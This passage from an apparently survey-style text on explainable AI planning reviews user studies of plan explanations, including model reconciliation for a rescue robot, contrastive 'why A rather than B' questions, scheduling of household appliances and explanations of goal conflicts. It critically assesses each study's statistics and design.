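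When people asked for an explanation, they judged the route correctly in the large majority of cases. But after a complete explanation, whether minimal or full, the correct answer was always "best possible", so someone who took every explanation as a sign of approval would have scored as well as someone who checked the map.

The plan patches are better evidence that people used what they read. On four or five of the 12 maps (the paper gives both numbers), the plan patch showed that the route would work but not that it was the best. The researchers counted "merely workable" as the correct answer for these maps, and people generally chose it. They could apparently tell whether an explanation showed that a route was the best.

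People didn't ask for an explanation in about 40 percent of the cases where their map showed a better route than the robot's, although according to the theory they should have. Under the scoring rules, skipping an explanation that would remove all doubt gives a higher expected score only to someone who is already more than 93 percent sure. People also asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the robot's route was the best one on their map.

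Chakraborti and colleagues attribute both patterns partly to people's limited ability to work out the best route. The method assumes that the person is as good at planning as the program. A commander who hasn't noticed the short corridor on the floor plan has no reason to find the long one odd, and may not see why the rubble matters. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) lists people's limited ability to draw inferences, along with differences between models, as a root cause of why people need explanations.

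The robot could also avoid explaining by choosing a route that already looks best on the commander's map. In a 2018 technical report by Chakraborti and colleagues on the same experiments, routes that needed no explanation had an average cost of 16. The robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 but needed explanations averaging 2.5 facts, and a compromise with one fact to explain had a cost of 8.5. The report also gives 382 cases in which a route called for an explanation, but 27 people with 12 maps each could have judged only 324 routes, so the percentages on how often people asked are best taken as approximate.

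Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the experiment. Since every route would have worked, this rise does not show that their trust was well calibrated. A later section covers experiments in which some of the plans are wrong.

### Pictures and text

The search-and-rescue maps made it easy to show a missing fact as a mark in a corridor. Many planning models have no such map, so programs usually present their explanations as text. *VizXP* (Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2021) tested whether pictures help people understand these explanations.

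The researchers recruited 200 people online and taught them a small delivery problem with two cities, two trucks, two aeroplanes and one package. Each participant's description of the problem contained a deliberate error. Half were not told that aeroplanes can fly only between airports, which the experiment called hubs, and the other half were told the wrong starting place for the package. Participants first wrote a plan that worked according to the faulty description. The researchers then explained the error, asked seven questions about the explanation and had participants correct their plans.

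One group received the explanation as text. The other used VizXP, which added two kinds of diagram to the text. The first showed the cities and where the trucks, aeroplanes and package were at each step. The second listed each action with its conditions and highlighted the ones that were missing or wrong. The researchers left out 30 people who failed to write a valid first plan and one who failed the attention checks.

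| | VizXP (86 people) | Text (83 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly (of 7) | 5.40 | 4.76 | 0.022 |
| People who corrected their plan | 69.8% | 62.7% | 0.41 |
| Average time to correct it | 203 seconds | 251 seconds | 0.48 |

The pictures improved understanding a little, but the experiment did not show that they helped people repair a plan. Among participants with a background in computer science, 79.3 percent of the VizXP group and 58.5 percent of the text group corrected their plans, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Kumar and colleagues expect a larger experiment to show a clear benefit.

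A third of the participants, 57 of 169, failed to correct their plans. Eleven people failed despite answering at least six of the seven questions correctly. Kumar and colleagues attribute these failures to typing mistakes and conclude that the questions measure understanding better than the repairs do. That may be right, but someone who has to deliver a package needs a working plan. The plan editor also let people test their plans in the first task but not in the second. Some may have relied on that test, which an explanation of the error would not have replaced.

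### When nobody knows what the user believes

In both experiments, the researchers knew what the participants believed about the task because the participants had learned about it from them. Outside the laboratory, the program has to estimate what the user believes. Chakraborti and colleagues defend the assumption that these beliefs are available to the program in search and rescue, where a team often starts with the same blueprint of the building. But the commander may have heard about the hole in the wall over the radio. If the program has no record of this and its explanation mentions only the rubble in the short corridor, the commander will wonder why the robot isn't going through the storeroom.

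*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes one remedy, "conformant" explanations, which work for every model the user might have. In the example, facts 1 and 4 justify the route whether or not the commander knows about the hole. Such an explanation is longer, and any given user may not need all of it.

Another remedy is to let people ask for what they are missing. In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested this with 97 people who had to find out why a household robot had lost its internet connection. A program gave 49 of them a single explanation, computed by assuming they knew everything in the introduction. The other 48 could pick from four follow-up questions and stop whenever they liked. On a four-question test, the single-explanation group averaged 0.30 and the dialogue group 2.60. Their satisfaction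 ratings were 2.94 and 3.57 out of 5, respectively.

Much of this very large difference may reflect how much information people received. The 37 people who asked more than one question averaged 3.02, while the 11 who asked only one averaged 1.18. But people chose how much to ask, so the more interested ones may have done better anyway. The score of 0.30 is also strangely low. If the test offered four answers to each question, guessing would produce an average of 1, so the single explanation probably left out what the test covered or led people to wrong answers. The experiment, in which nobody had to judge a plan, supports letting people ask further questions, but it doesn't show that a dialogue works better than a longer written explanation.

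*Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) presents Persona, a program that uses a dialogue to estimate what each person believes. Persona assigns a probability to every set of beliefs the person might hold. When the person responds to an argument, the program converts their stated confidence into a probability. If that probability is 0.9, for example, the sets of beliefs that fit the argument together receive 90 percent of the total probability. The program learns each person's conversion from earlier rounds of the dialogue.

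Tang and colleagues analysed data from 184 people who argued with an AI assistant about whether a fictional venue suited a company event. After each round, participants ranked four views of the venue, and the researchers compared these rankings with Persona's estimates. Persona predicted the rankings better than older methods. It also did better than a version without the personal adjustment in rounds two to four, but not detectably in round five. The adjustment gave no detectable advantage in estimating how strongly people believed individual arguments (p = 0.57).

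So a program can learn something about a person's beliefs from a short exchange. The experiment did not test whether explanations based on such estimates are better, and Tang and colleagues leave planning and scheduling for future work. There are also many more possible beliefs about a building than four views of a venue.

### What a short explanation leaves out

A minimally complete explanation can lead someone to judge a plan correctly for the time being but leave them with a wrong picture of the task. The commander who hears only about the rubble in the short corridor accepts the robot's route but still expects it to take 12 minutes. If a medic needs the robot at the laboratory within 10 minutes, the commander will wrongly conclude that it can't get there in time. The minimally monotonic explanation guarantees that this plan will continue to look optimal, but it also omits the open fire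 door, so the commander would make the same mistake.

Chakraborti and colleagues reply that people often leave things out. Doctors tell patients less than they tell other doctors, and schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. This is a fair defence when the person has only one decision to make. But a commander running a rescue operation uses the same map for many decisions, so the students who marked every difference may have had the better instinct, at least for small maps.

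The method also requires every change to agree with the planner's model. The 2017 paper points out that without this rule, a program could justify its plans with statements that are false according to its own model. The rule prevents such lies, but a program can still make its plan look good by selecting which true facts to present.

Requiring the plan to be optimal is also a problem because planners often can't find an optimal plan. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* questions whether explanations need one. Chakraborti and colleagues offer a quicker test, which accepts an explanation if the plan now works in the person's model, every step serves a purpose, and either the plan now looks more efficient than it did or the one the person expected no longer works. This test can accept an explanation too early. If a commander already knows about the hole in the wall, telling them about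 the rubble in the short corridor would pass the test, even though the storeroom would still look faster.

### When the planner's model is wrong

Suppose the robot's sensors have mistaken a hanging plastic sheet in the short corridor for rubble. The program would give the same explanation, because it can only bring Mᴴ closer to Mᴿ. A commander who had rightly doubted the route might then stop doubting it. The 2017 paper mentions that the person could instead negotiate a change to the robot's model, but its method provides no way to do this.

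The explanation at least states the false fact, so a firefighter who has just walked through the short corridor would know at once that the robot is wrong. Errors that the planner and the person share are more dangerous. If both maps show a sound floor in the long corridor but the floor has burned through, the maps don't differ on that point, so no explanation, however long, will mention the floor.

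Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, let the user correct the robot. They built their system for a robot arm on a wheelchair, which helps people with severe motor impairments in everyday tasks, and ran experiments with the real robot and a simulated copy. The system does not need a formal model of what the user believes. When the user asks why the arm can't do something, a language model compares the question with the robot's records and checks in turn:

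1. whether the robot has any record of that kind of object
2. whether the action is in fact possible now
3. whether the robot has located the object in the room
4. whether some condition for the action is missing

If none of these checks explains the problem, the system tells the user that the robot has not been trained for the action.

The user can accept the answer or contradict it. If the robot won't open a drawer because its records list the drawer as already open, the user can say that it is closed, and the system changes the record. If the robot has failed to find an object, an AI model that interprets images first searches the camera image for it and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that doesn't help, the system adds the object on the user's word. Users cannot teach the robot new kinds of object or new skills this way.

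Letting the user settle disagreements makes sense when the user is sitting in front of the drawer. It would be a bad rule for the commander, who has an old floor plan and cannot see the rubble. In that case, it would be sensible to send the robot to look again before changing either model.

The user may also have a good reason to prefer another plan even if both models describe the building correctly. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a method in which users add constraints, see the resulting plan, and may end up convinced that their own plan is better.

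## Answering why the plan does this rather than that

A program that explains a plan by correcting the user's beliefs has to know or estimate those beliefs. It can avoid this if the user says which alternative they had in mind. A contrastive question has the form "why A rather than B?", and a planner can answer it by producing a plan that includes B and showing it next to the original. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues first studied what people ask about plans, then built a program to answer the most common questions.

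### What people ask

Fifteen people with no background in planning watched animations of three plans. In the first, a family crossed a river by boat. In the second, trucks and aeroplanes delivered six packages, and in the third, a robot arranged objects on a grid. The researchers explained each task in detail, and participants wrote down questions until they ran out. They asked 168 questions, including 157 "why" questions. Krarup and colleagues classed 151 of these, or 90 percent of all the questions, as contrastive questions about the plan, and sorted them into seven types. The table lists the types and the constraint that each puts on the new plan.

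| Question | Times asked | What the new plan must do |
|---|---|---|
| Why is A in the plan, rather than left out? | 75 | Leave out A |
| Why A at this point, rather than B? | 35 | Do B at this point |
| Why is A not in the plan? | 17 | Include A |
| Why is A before B, rather than after it (or the reverse)? | 10 | Reverse the order |
| Why is A outside a certain period, rather than only within it? | 6 | Do A only within that period |
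| Why is A at this time, rather than at least so much earlier or later? | 6 | Move A by at least that much |
| Why is A not done within a certain period? | 2 | Do A within that period |
| Anything else | 17 | – |

The 90 percent figure depends on reading every "why A?" as "why A rather than not A?". Only 35 questions, about a fifth, named a different action the person had expected at that point. Someone who asks why the van goes to the school may have another route in mind, or may have forgotten that there is a parcel for the school. Seeing a second plan would help someone with another route in mind more than someone who had forgotten the parcel.

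The participants also knew the rules of each task, and for two of the three animations the researchers asked only for questions about decisions in the plan. The preprint of *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* cites a study by Penney and colleagues in which people assessed a program that played the computer game StarCraft. Over 70 percent of their questions were "what" questions, mostly about information the game had hidden from them. When engineers automated drilling with a planner, users first asked how the planning model worked, and asked about particular actions only after they trusted it. The list of types therefore probably suits the van driver, who knows the task, better than a newcomer.

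### From a question to a second plan

To answer a question, the program adds a constraint to the planning model and runs the same planner again. If the new plan must include action A, the program adds the fact "A has happened" to the goals, and only A can make that fact true. If the plan must leave out A, the program adds the fact "A has not happened", which is true at the start and must be true at the end. For "why A at this point rather than B?", it keeps the plan up to that point, inserts B and replans the rest.

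The screen then shows both plans side by side with their costs, and colours mark the actions that are new, moved or missing. The user can accept either plan or ask another question about either one.

The van with three deliveries can illustrate the possible answers. As before, the planner tries customers in alphabetical order and stops at its first valid plan, which visits the café, the school and then the pharmacy, with 65 minutes of driving. The user asks three separate questions about it.

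| Question | New constraint | New plan | Driving (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the school before the pharmacy, rather than after it? | Pharmacy before school | None | – |
| Why the café before the school, rather than after it? | School before café | School, café, pharmacy | 80 |
| Why the café before the pharmacy, rather than after it? | Pharmacy before café | School, pharmacy, café | 55 |

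The first question has no solution, because the school's gate closes before the van can leave the pharmacy. But the program reports only that it found no plan, so the user has to work out why. (The next section covers programs that name the conflicting goals.) With three customers, the planner can try every order and prove that no plan exists. In a larger problem it may run out of time, and then the user can't tell whether a plan exists.

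The answer to the second question seems to justify the original plan, since the alternative takes 15 minutes longer. This is misleading because the best route, at 55 minutes, also visits the school before the café. The planner stopped searching at the 80-minute route, before finding the best one. The third question happens to lead the planner to the best route.

### Why a question can improve the plan

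If a planner always found the optimal plan, no question could lead to a lower-cost one. A question adds a constraint to the planning model, and a constraint only rules plans out, so every plan that satisfies it was already available. In symbols, best(M) ≤ best(M + c), where M is the model, c is the constraint, and best is the cost of the optimal plan.

A planner that stops early gives no such guarantee. Its first plan may not be the best one, and a constraint can block the part of the search where it found that plan, which can lead it to a better one. In the van example, the third question ruled out starting at the café, and the school gate ruled out starting at the pharmacy. The planner therefore had to start at the school, and the only remaining order was the best one.

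In a preprint, Krarup and colleagues tested how often questions lead to better plans by generating 840 random questions about 12 problems from planning competitions. In one problem, where trucks and hoists move and stack crates, the original plan took 256.2 units of time. One question led to a plan that was 84.8 units shorter, or about a third. They found that many questions about the harder problems produced better plans, although the questions weren't aimed at weak points. Questions about the easiest problems never did, perhaps because those plans were already optimal.

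If the planner answers with a better plan than the original, someone looking for mistakes has proof that the original was not optimal according to the model. The user doesn't need to know how the planner searches to see this. A worse plan proves much less, because the planner may have missed a better one with B in it. A doubtful step is therefore worth asking about in more than one way. Someone who asked only the second question about the van would have kept a route that wastes ten minutes.

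Each question requires a new search, though this was usually quick in the tests. On each problem, the median increase over the original planning time was less than four seconds. The planner found no plan within the time limit for 86 of the 840 questions. Thirty of these came from the 120 questions that required leaving out an action, probably because some of those actions were essential. The researchers also added up to 12 constraints one after another to each of 30 problems, and the planner still solved 20 of the problems with all 12 in place.

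### When the new plan misses the point

People often ask about one action when they want a broader change to the plan. In Borgo and colleagues' two-truck example, a user who wants to keep one truck in reserve asks why the planner doesn't load the first package into the truck that carries the second. If the added constraint only requires that truck to carry the first package, the planner swaps the packages and still uses both trucks.

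Replanning only from the moment of the suggested loading puts both packages in one truck, but the resulting plan can take longer than necessary. Suppose that in the original plan, one of the two drivers first has to walk for 60 units of time to reach the trucks. The new plan keeps this walk, although the other driver could make both deliveries alone, and it finishes after 186 units instead of 104. The user would conclude that using one truck takes far longer than it really does. Borgo and colleagues avoid this by also replanning the steps before the suggested action.

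A planner can also satisfy a constraint in a pointless way. In Krarup and colleagues' main example, two warehouse robots move two pallets between six shelves, and a robot has to prepare a shelf before either robot can unload there. The original plan takes 20.0 units of time. When the user asks why one robot, Tom, doesn't prepare shelf 4, the new plan has Tom prepare it, but neither robot uses the shelf, and the work takes 23.0 units. The researchers then required the suggested action to contribute to a goal. In the resulting plan, Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and picks it up again, and the work takes 29.0 units.

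Even a sensible comparison may not make the reason clear. After preparing the last shelf, Tom drives on to the next one for no apparent reason. Without this drive, the plan takes 23.5 units, because Tom would be standing where Jerry has to deliver a pallet. The user can see that the drive is useful from how long each plan takes, but has to compare two lists of 13 actions to find out why.

Krarup and colleagues tested their program on this warehouse plan with 20 volunteers. Ten saw the two plans with their differences highlighted and their costs compared, while the other ten saw the plans without this help. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 in the first group and 3 in the second. Both groups could ask questions, so the test measured the value of the highlighting and cost comparison, not of asking questions. The paper reports a t-value of 5.57 and a p-value of about 0.0000001, but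 with 20 people that t-value would give a p-value of about 0.00003. The calculation probably treated each person's several ratings as if they came from different people.

Some volunteers wanted reasons as well as differences. One expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else", and another wanted the explanation as a sentence. A language model could write such sentences and let people type their questions instead of picking actions from a menu. But it would have to translate each typed question into a constraint, and the two-truck example shows how much the choice of constraint matters.

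### A week of household appliances

Liu, McAreavey and Liu (2024), in *A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning*, tested contrastive questions with 128 people online. Their program, Cuttlefish, schedules a week for a home with a washer, a dryer, a dishwasher, an electric car and a battery. The price of electricity changes every hour, and the home can sell power back to the grid. At the real London prices from November 2019 used in the study, buying a kilowatt-hour cost 5.88 to 35 pence and selling one earned 3.96 to 17.68 pence. The planner looks for the lowest bill that meets the household's requirements. The researchers wrote their own planner because they found no standard one that could handle these hourly changes in cost.

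Participants judged one schedule for each of two fictional people. Alice works office hours, is at home two days a week and needs one wash. Bob works nights, needs two washes and can run the washer and dryer only between 7:00 and 15:00. Sixty-five participants saw only the recommended schedules and the prices. The other 63 also had to ask at least five questions about each schedule by choosing an appliance and entering a period and a number of runs. The program then showed a second schedule and the increase in the bill. Afterwards, everyone rated the schedules from 1 to 7.

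| Average rating | With questions | Without questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand, Alice | 5.58 | 5.22 | 0.055 |
| Easy to understand, Bob | 5.33 | 5.08 | 0.169 |
| Satisfaction, Alice | 5.72 | 5.34 | 0.033 |
| Satisfaction, Bob | 5.63 | 5.02 | 0.010 |
| Helpfulness, Alice | 5.94 | 5.57 | 0.029 |
| Helpfulness, Bob | 5.58 | 5.20 | 0.076 |

People who could ask questions were significantly more satisfied with both schedules. They also rated Alice's schedule, but not Bob's, as significantly more helpful, and found neither significantly easier to understand. The evidence for these differences is weak. Liu and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. With ordinary two-sided tests, only the difference in satisfaction with Bob's schedule would remain significant, and it would no longer be significant after correcting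 for the six comparisons. People who could ask questions also spent a median of 55 minutes on the study, compared with 15 for the other group, so some of the difference in ratings may come from spending longer with the schedules.

The experiment did not measure whether people could spot a bad schedule. Both schedules were optimal according to the planning model, and participants only gave ratings and comments. Higher satisfaction is appropriate for a good schedule, but asking questions might raise satisfaction with a bad one just as much.

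In the comments from people who couldn't ask questions, 13 doubted the timing of particular tasks in Bob's schedule and five thought a cheaper schedule existed. In the group that could ask questions, only three commented on the timing of Bob's tasks. Most of that group's timing comments, across both schedules, were about the washer and dryer. These participants expected the dryer to run after the washer, a rule the researchers had left out of the version they tested, so they had noticed a real gap in the planning model. Asking questions may have removed mistaken doubts while leaving this justified one, but there are too few comments to establish that.

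Participants could not give the program the missing rule directly, because a question could only ask for a number of runs within a period. This limit also led to misleading answers. Suppose someone asks why Alice's wash isn't at 2:00. Her requirements rule out washing between 23:00 and 7:00, so the program keeps the daytime wash and adds a second one at night. The extra wash raises the bill, whereas moving the only wash to the night might have lowered it.

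The planner took an average of 117.5 seconds per question, and slow answers were the most common complaint about the interface. Someone planning a week at home can wait two minutes, but the drone operators in Clare's experiments typically replanned once or twice a minute, so they would have had a new schedule before the answer arrived.

### Two plans with the same mistake

The program uses the same planning model to evaluate both plans in a comparison, so an error in the model can make a bad plan look well justified. Suppose the van's planner proposes the order school, pharmacy, café, and its model again leaves out the roadworks between the first two stops. The driver asks why the van doesn't go to the café straight after the school, and the program estimates that this would take 80 minutes instead of 55, although the planner's route really takes 85. A driver who had only heard a rumour of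 roadworks might well accept the planner's route.

The driver could get a better result by asking why the van drives from the school to the pharmacy at all. The program then has to leave out that drive, and the only valid order left is school, café, pharmacy, which is the best route in reality. The driver can accept it even though the program's costs are wrong.

This works because the constraint removes plans that the model wrongly allows. If the model wrongly forbids a plan, adding constraints won't help, and somebody has to correct the model first. Suppose the school now accepts deliveries until 10:00, which makes the order café, pharmacy, school possible, but the model still has the gate closing at 9:00. The program will never propose that order, and anyone who asks for the pharmacy before the school will get the answer that no such plan exists.

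The user also has to think of a useful alternative to ask about. A newcomer could ask the program to leave out each step in turn, and the results of the random questions suggest that this would sometimes improve a plan. Such questions would not have helped much in the flight-planning experiment, where one pilot rejected the better western route because of turbulence. If he had asked the program why it didn't go west, it would have applied its own limits on turbulence and probably confirmed his choice. It would have been more useful to ask what would happen if the storms moved, but Krarup and colleagues' method could not take that question, because users can ask only about actions and objects already in the planning model.

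## Showing which goals cannot be met together

When the van's user asked why the school came before the pharmacy, the program reported only that it had found no plan with the reverse order. A more useful answer would have added that reversing the order means giving up the school delivery. Rebecca Eifler, Jörg Hoffmann and colleagues have developed a way to compute such answers when the user has more wishes than any plan can meet.

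Their method supports iterative planning, which David Smith proposed in 2012 for space missions. The user picks the wishes that the next plan must meet, sees which others it also meets, asks why a wish was not met, and picks again. This spares people from putting a number on each wish in advance, which was the difficulty with the van's penalty for lateness.

Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, call such a wish a plan property, a statement that is either true or false of any given plan, such as "dinner is cooked" or "shopping comes before sport". Some sets of properties cannot all be true of the same plan. Such a set is a minimal unsolvable goal subset (MUGS), or more simply a conflict, if dropping any one property makes it possible to satisfy the rest together.

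### Four wishes for one afternoon

Suppose a parent has five hours free and four wishes. Shopping takes 1 hour, a child's football match 3, a visit to the grandmother 2.5 and cooking dinner 1.5. Together they take eight hours, so the program tries leaving out one at a time:

| Properties | Hours | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping, match, visit | 6.5 | No |
| Shopping, match, dinner | 5.5 | No |
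| Shopping, visit, dinner | 5 | Yes |
| Match, visit, dinner | 7 | No |

It then tries smaller sets. The match and the visit together take 5.5 hours, which is too long, but every other pair fits. There are therefore two conflicts, {match, visit} and {shopping, match, dinner}. The other two impossible sets of three don't count as conflicts because each contains both the match and the visit, which are already impossible together.

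Now suppose the current plan includes shopping, the visit and dinner, and the parent asks why it leaves out the match. Write p for the property in question and T for the set of properties that are true of the current plan. The program looks for every conflict C that contains p and whose other members are all in T, and then removes p from it:

answer = { C \ {p} : p ∈ C and C ⊆ T ∪ {p} }

Both conflicts qualify. Removing the match from the first leaves {visit}, and removing it from the second leaves {shopping, dinner}. To add the match, the parent has to give up at least one property from each set, which means the visit and either shopping or dinner.

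This answer covers every plan the model allows. Forcing the match into a plan and comparing costs would show only one alternative, which might also differ from the original for unrelated reasons. Crosscheck's notes on the Mars rover's schedule were similarly limited because they explained only one run of the scheduler.

### Why conflicts take long to compute

The parent's conflicts can be found by adding up hours, but most planning problems are harder. *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, by Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, gives an example with the same pattern of conflicts, in which two trucks with limited fuel deliver packages. The properties include avoiding a certain road and carrying two packages in the same truck. Whether one plan can have all the properties in a set depends on the routes, so a planner has to search for such a plan. To show that none exists, it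 has to rule out every plan.

With n properties there are 2ⁿ sets, or 16 for four properties, 8,192 for 13 and 524,288 for 19. The program can skip many of them. For example, once it has found that shopping, the visit and dinner fit together, it doesn't need to test any two of them. But in the worst case, the number of searches grows exponentially with the number of properties.

Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues reduced the work by exploring the possible states once and reading off which properties can occur together. They tested this on 1,517 standard problems, with budgets set to various fractions of the cost of the best known plan. With a budget of three quarters of that cost, their best new method found all the conflicts in 745 problems, about half of the total, compared with 522 for the best earlier method.

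In experiments with people, the researchers computed all the conflicts beforehand so that participants would get quick answers. This required a fixed list of properties, so participants could not add new wishes during the experiment.

### Three tasks with and without questions

In *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, Eifler and Hoffmann (2020) first tried the method on six planning researchers from their own group. The three who could ask questions each reached 9 of 14 possible points. Of the three who could not, two averaged 8.5 and one gave up early. The test was too small to show much, but it did reveal that the tool could not yet explain why an initial selection of goals was impossible. Almost everyone started with such a selection.

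In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger experiment on a website they had built for it. They recruited 100 people online for each of three tasks, and half of each group could ask questions. In "Parent's Afternoon", a parent drives family members to activities and runs errands. "Transport" involves delivering packages with limited fuel, and "Rovers" involves collecting and sending data on Mars.

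In each round, a participant ticked the properties that the next plan had to have. If a plan existed, people with questions could ask why it lacked another property. Sometimes the program answered that a plan could have that property too, but the planner had only been set to meet the ticked ones. Otherwise it listed what the person would have to give up to get the property. If no plan existed, they could ask why, and the program listed the conflicts among the ticked properties.

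Each property was worth a fixed number of points, which neither the planner nor the explanations took into account. A person's score was the best total they had reached so far, as a share of the maximum. *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues), an earlier version of the study with 40 people per task, gives more detail on the design. Participants received £5 plus a bonus of £1.50 for reaching 60 percent of the maximum, £2 for 80 percent or £2.50 for 100 percent. The researchers tried to build tasks in which most conflicts involved more than two properties, because people easily spot and remember conflicts between two.

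The table gives p-values for the difference in average score between people with and without questions in the 2022 study.

| Task | Source of conflicts | Properties | Conflicts | p, 9 min | p, 18 min | p, 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Fuel | 15 | 37 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Parent's Afternoon | Time | 13 | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rovers | Time and resources | 14 | 102 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

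In Parent's Afternoon, people who could ask questions did significantly better throughout. In Transport, the two groups did equally well at first, and those who could ask questions did better from about 15 minutes. In Rovers, they progressed faster early, but the others caught up. The paper reports these differences as curves and p-values, without standardised effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much the explanations helped.

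Rovers was the last task, and many participants had already used the website for the earlier ones. Among them, the advantage of being able to ask questions looked larger, but it could still be due to chance (p = 0.40 after 30 minutes). Eifler and colleagues suggest that experience with the tool matters more in a task with so many conflicts.

The comparison probably favours the explanations somewhat, because the researchers excluded people who could ask questions but never did. This removed about a quarter of the newcomers in that group. In the earlier version's Transport task, they excluded 9 of the 29 newcomers who could ask questions and only 2 of the 22 who could not. People who ignore a main feature of the tool may also put less effort into the task, and similar people in the group without questions would have stayed in the comparison. Keeping everyone who could ask questions would have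 avoided this bias.

### What a better score means

A higher score means that someone found a better combination of properties among those the planning model allows. This requires understanding the trade-offs, so the results for two of the three tasks are good evidence that the explanations can help people understand them. But iterative planning is meant to help people who don't yet know how much each wish matters to them, and the fixed points removed that uncertainty. Eifler and colleagues acknowledge that a standard algorithm could have used the points to find the best selection.

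The score does not measure whether people notice that the planning model is wrong. If a neighbour can drive the child home, the match takes only 2.5 hours of the parent's time and leaves time for the visit, but the model still counts 3 hours, so the program reports a conflict. Its answer mentions the visit but omits the 3-hour figure, which the parent could have corrected.

In the experiment, participants could score points only by working within the model. *Iterative Planning with MUGS Explanations*, by Schmalz, Groß and colleagues, reports that participants saw which properties each plan satisfied but never the plans themselves. They therefore could not have noticed a strange route or an impossible step.

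Some participants had doubts about the model. When the researchers asked people without questions what explanations they would have liked, 14 percent of the answers concerned what the model allowed, which conflicts between goals don't explain. One person wanted to know whether a truck could leave a package somewhere for another truck to pick up, and another whether a guitar could stay at the music lesson.

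A few people in the earlier version also wanted to know why certain goals were incompatible. For the van, the reason is that the school's gate closes at 9:00, which a list of conflicting deliveries would leave out. Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann (2022), in *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts Through Constraint Relaxations*, approach this by considering looser constraints, which for the van could mean a later closing time.

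### Lists that are hard to read

Even a correct list of conflicts can confuse people. In the earlier version, three participants weren't sure whether choosing one property ruled out just one of the others listed with it or all of them. The paper's answer is all of them, but this is true only in the sense that the others can't all be kept together. The parent who adds the match, for example, has to drop only one of shopping and dinner.

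In a 2026 follow-up, Schmalz and colleagues replaced the list with a diagram that shows how often each property, and each pair of properties, appears in a conflict. They also tested a version that doesn't use the planner. Once the program has all the conflicts, it can confirm that a selection of properties is possible by checking that the selection contains none of them. This check takes a few seconds, whereas computing a plan took 25 seconds on average and up to five minutes.

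With 30 people per version and the same three kinds of task, neither change consistently affected scores. People did significantly better with the planner in one task, which the paper calls Transport in one place and Parent's Afternoon in another. The planner can help because its plan may happen to satisfy properties that the user didn't tick. Schmalz and colleagues conclude that example plans may not be needed, but a study with groups this small could easily miss a moderate benefit. Participants again saw only which properties a plan satisfied, so the study also didn't test whether reading the plan would help.

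### Asking about conflicts in a chat

Eifler and Fouilhé (2025) presented a version of the website in which people can ask about conflicts in their own words. A large language model, which does no planning itself, identifies the type of question and the properties it concerns. The conflict program then computes the answer, and the language model puts it into a sentence.

The chat also answers questions about how to fit something in. It uses corrections, which are minimal sets of properties to drop so that the rest become possible. If the parent wants all four things, there are three corrections: drop the match, drop the visit and shopping, or drop the visit and dinner. Each correction removes at least one property from every conflict.

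*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) tested the chat in a study of 131 people, using a larger version of Parent's Afternoon with 19 properties and 224 conflicts. Sixty-six people used the chat, and the other 65 picked questions from a menu and received answers in fixed wording. An earlier pilot had shown that people struggled to think of questions, so the chat suggested some. Participants had 15 minutes to score as many of the 27 possible points as they could.

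| | Chat | Menu |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score (of 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People who reached 27 | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

Scores were almost the same with the menu and the chat. The reported spread gives a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference, from 1.2 points in favour of the menu to 1.8 in favour of the chat. People rated the chat significantly more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier. They also asked half as many questions with the chat, partly because one question, such as whether anything else would fit, could cover many properties at once.

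The scores don't support the claim in the paper's discussion that the study provides evidence of better performance with the chat. The discussion also points out that people who asked more questions in the chat scored higher (a correlation of 0.33), while the menu group showed no such link. Asking more may have helped, but people who try harder probably also ask more.

The researchers checked 100 of the typed or suggested questions and found that the language model had interpreted 91 correctly. Most of the errors only forced the user to clarify the question. The researchers did not measure how often the model's answers matched the conflicts the program had computed, though wrong answers could do more harm than misread questions. If the parent hears only that the match means giving up the visit, they may keep both shopping and dinner, and the next attempt at a plan will fail and expose the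 mistake. But if the parent hears that the match can't fit at all when it can, they probably won't try it, and the mistake will go unnoticed.

The chat can also turn a new wish, such as never taking the children shopping, into a formula for the planner, and translate the formula back into plain language for the user to check. This could help people add preferences missing from the model. To give everyone the same task, Fouilhé and colleagues switched this feature off during the experiment, so we don't yet know whether people would notice a wrong translation.

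## Judging plans from a planner that is sometimes wrong

The experiments on explanations in the last three sections can't show how often people catch a planner's errors, because the plans contained so few. Every route in the search-and-rescue mission would have worked, for example, and both household schedules were optimal. Other experiments have mixed good advice with bad and measured whether people could tell them apart.

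### The meal behind each instruction

Das, Kim and Chernova (2022), in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, gave novices an aid that sometimes recommended a poor step and later stopped working. Participants played a chef in a computer game, moving ingredients between stations for cutting, cooking and plating, and had to deliver each meal by a set time. After every move, a planner worked out the best way to continue, and a character called Manager Molly displayed the next step. Players could follow it or choose another.

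A basic aid shows only the next step. Das and colleagues added the subgoal, the part of the overall goal that the step serves, which in this game was a particular meal. They compared these messages with instructions alone and with causal-link chains, an older kind of explanation that lists what the step makes possible later.

| Kind of message | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | Chop the tomato | Move to the gather station |
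| Causal-link chain | …for the salad, the pasta or the veggie burger | …to move the tomato |
| Subgoal | …for the salad | …for preparing the pasta |

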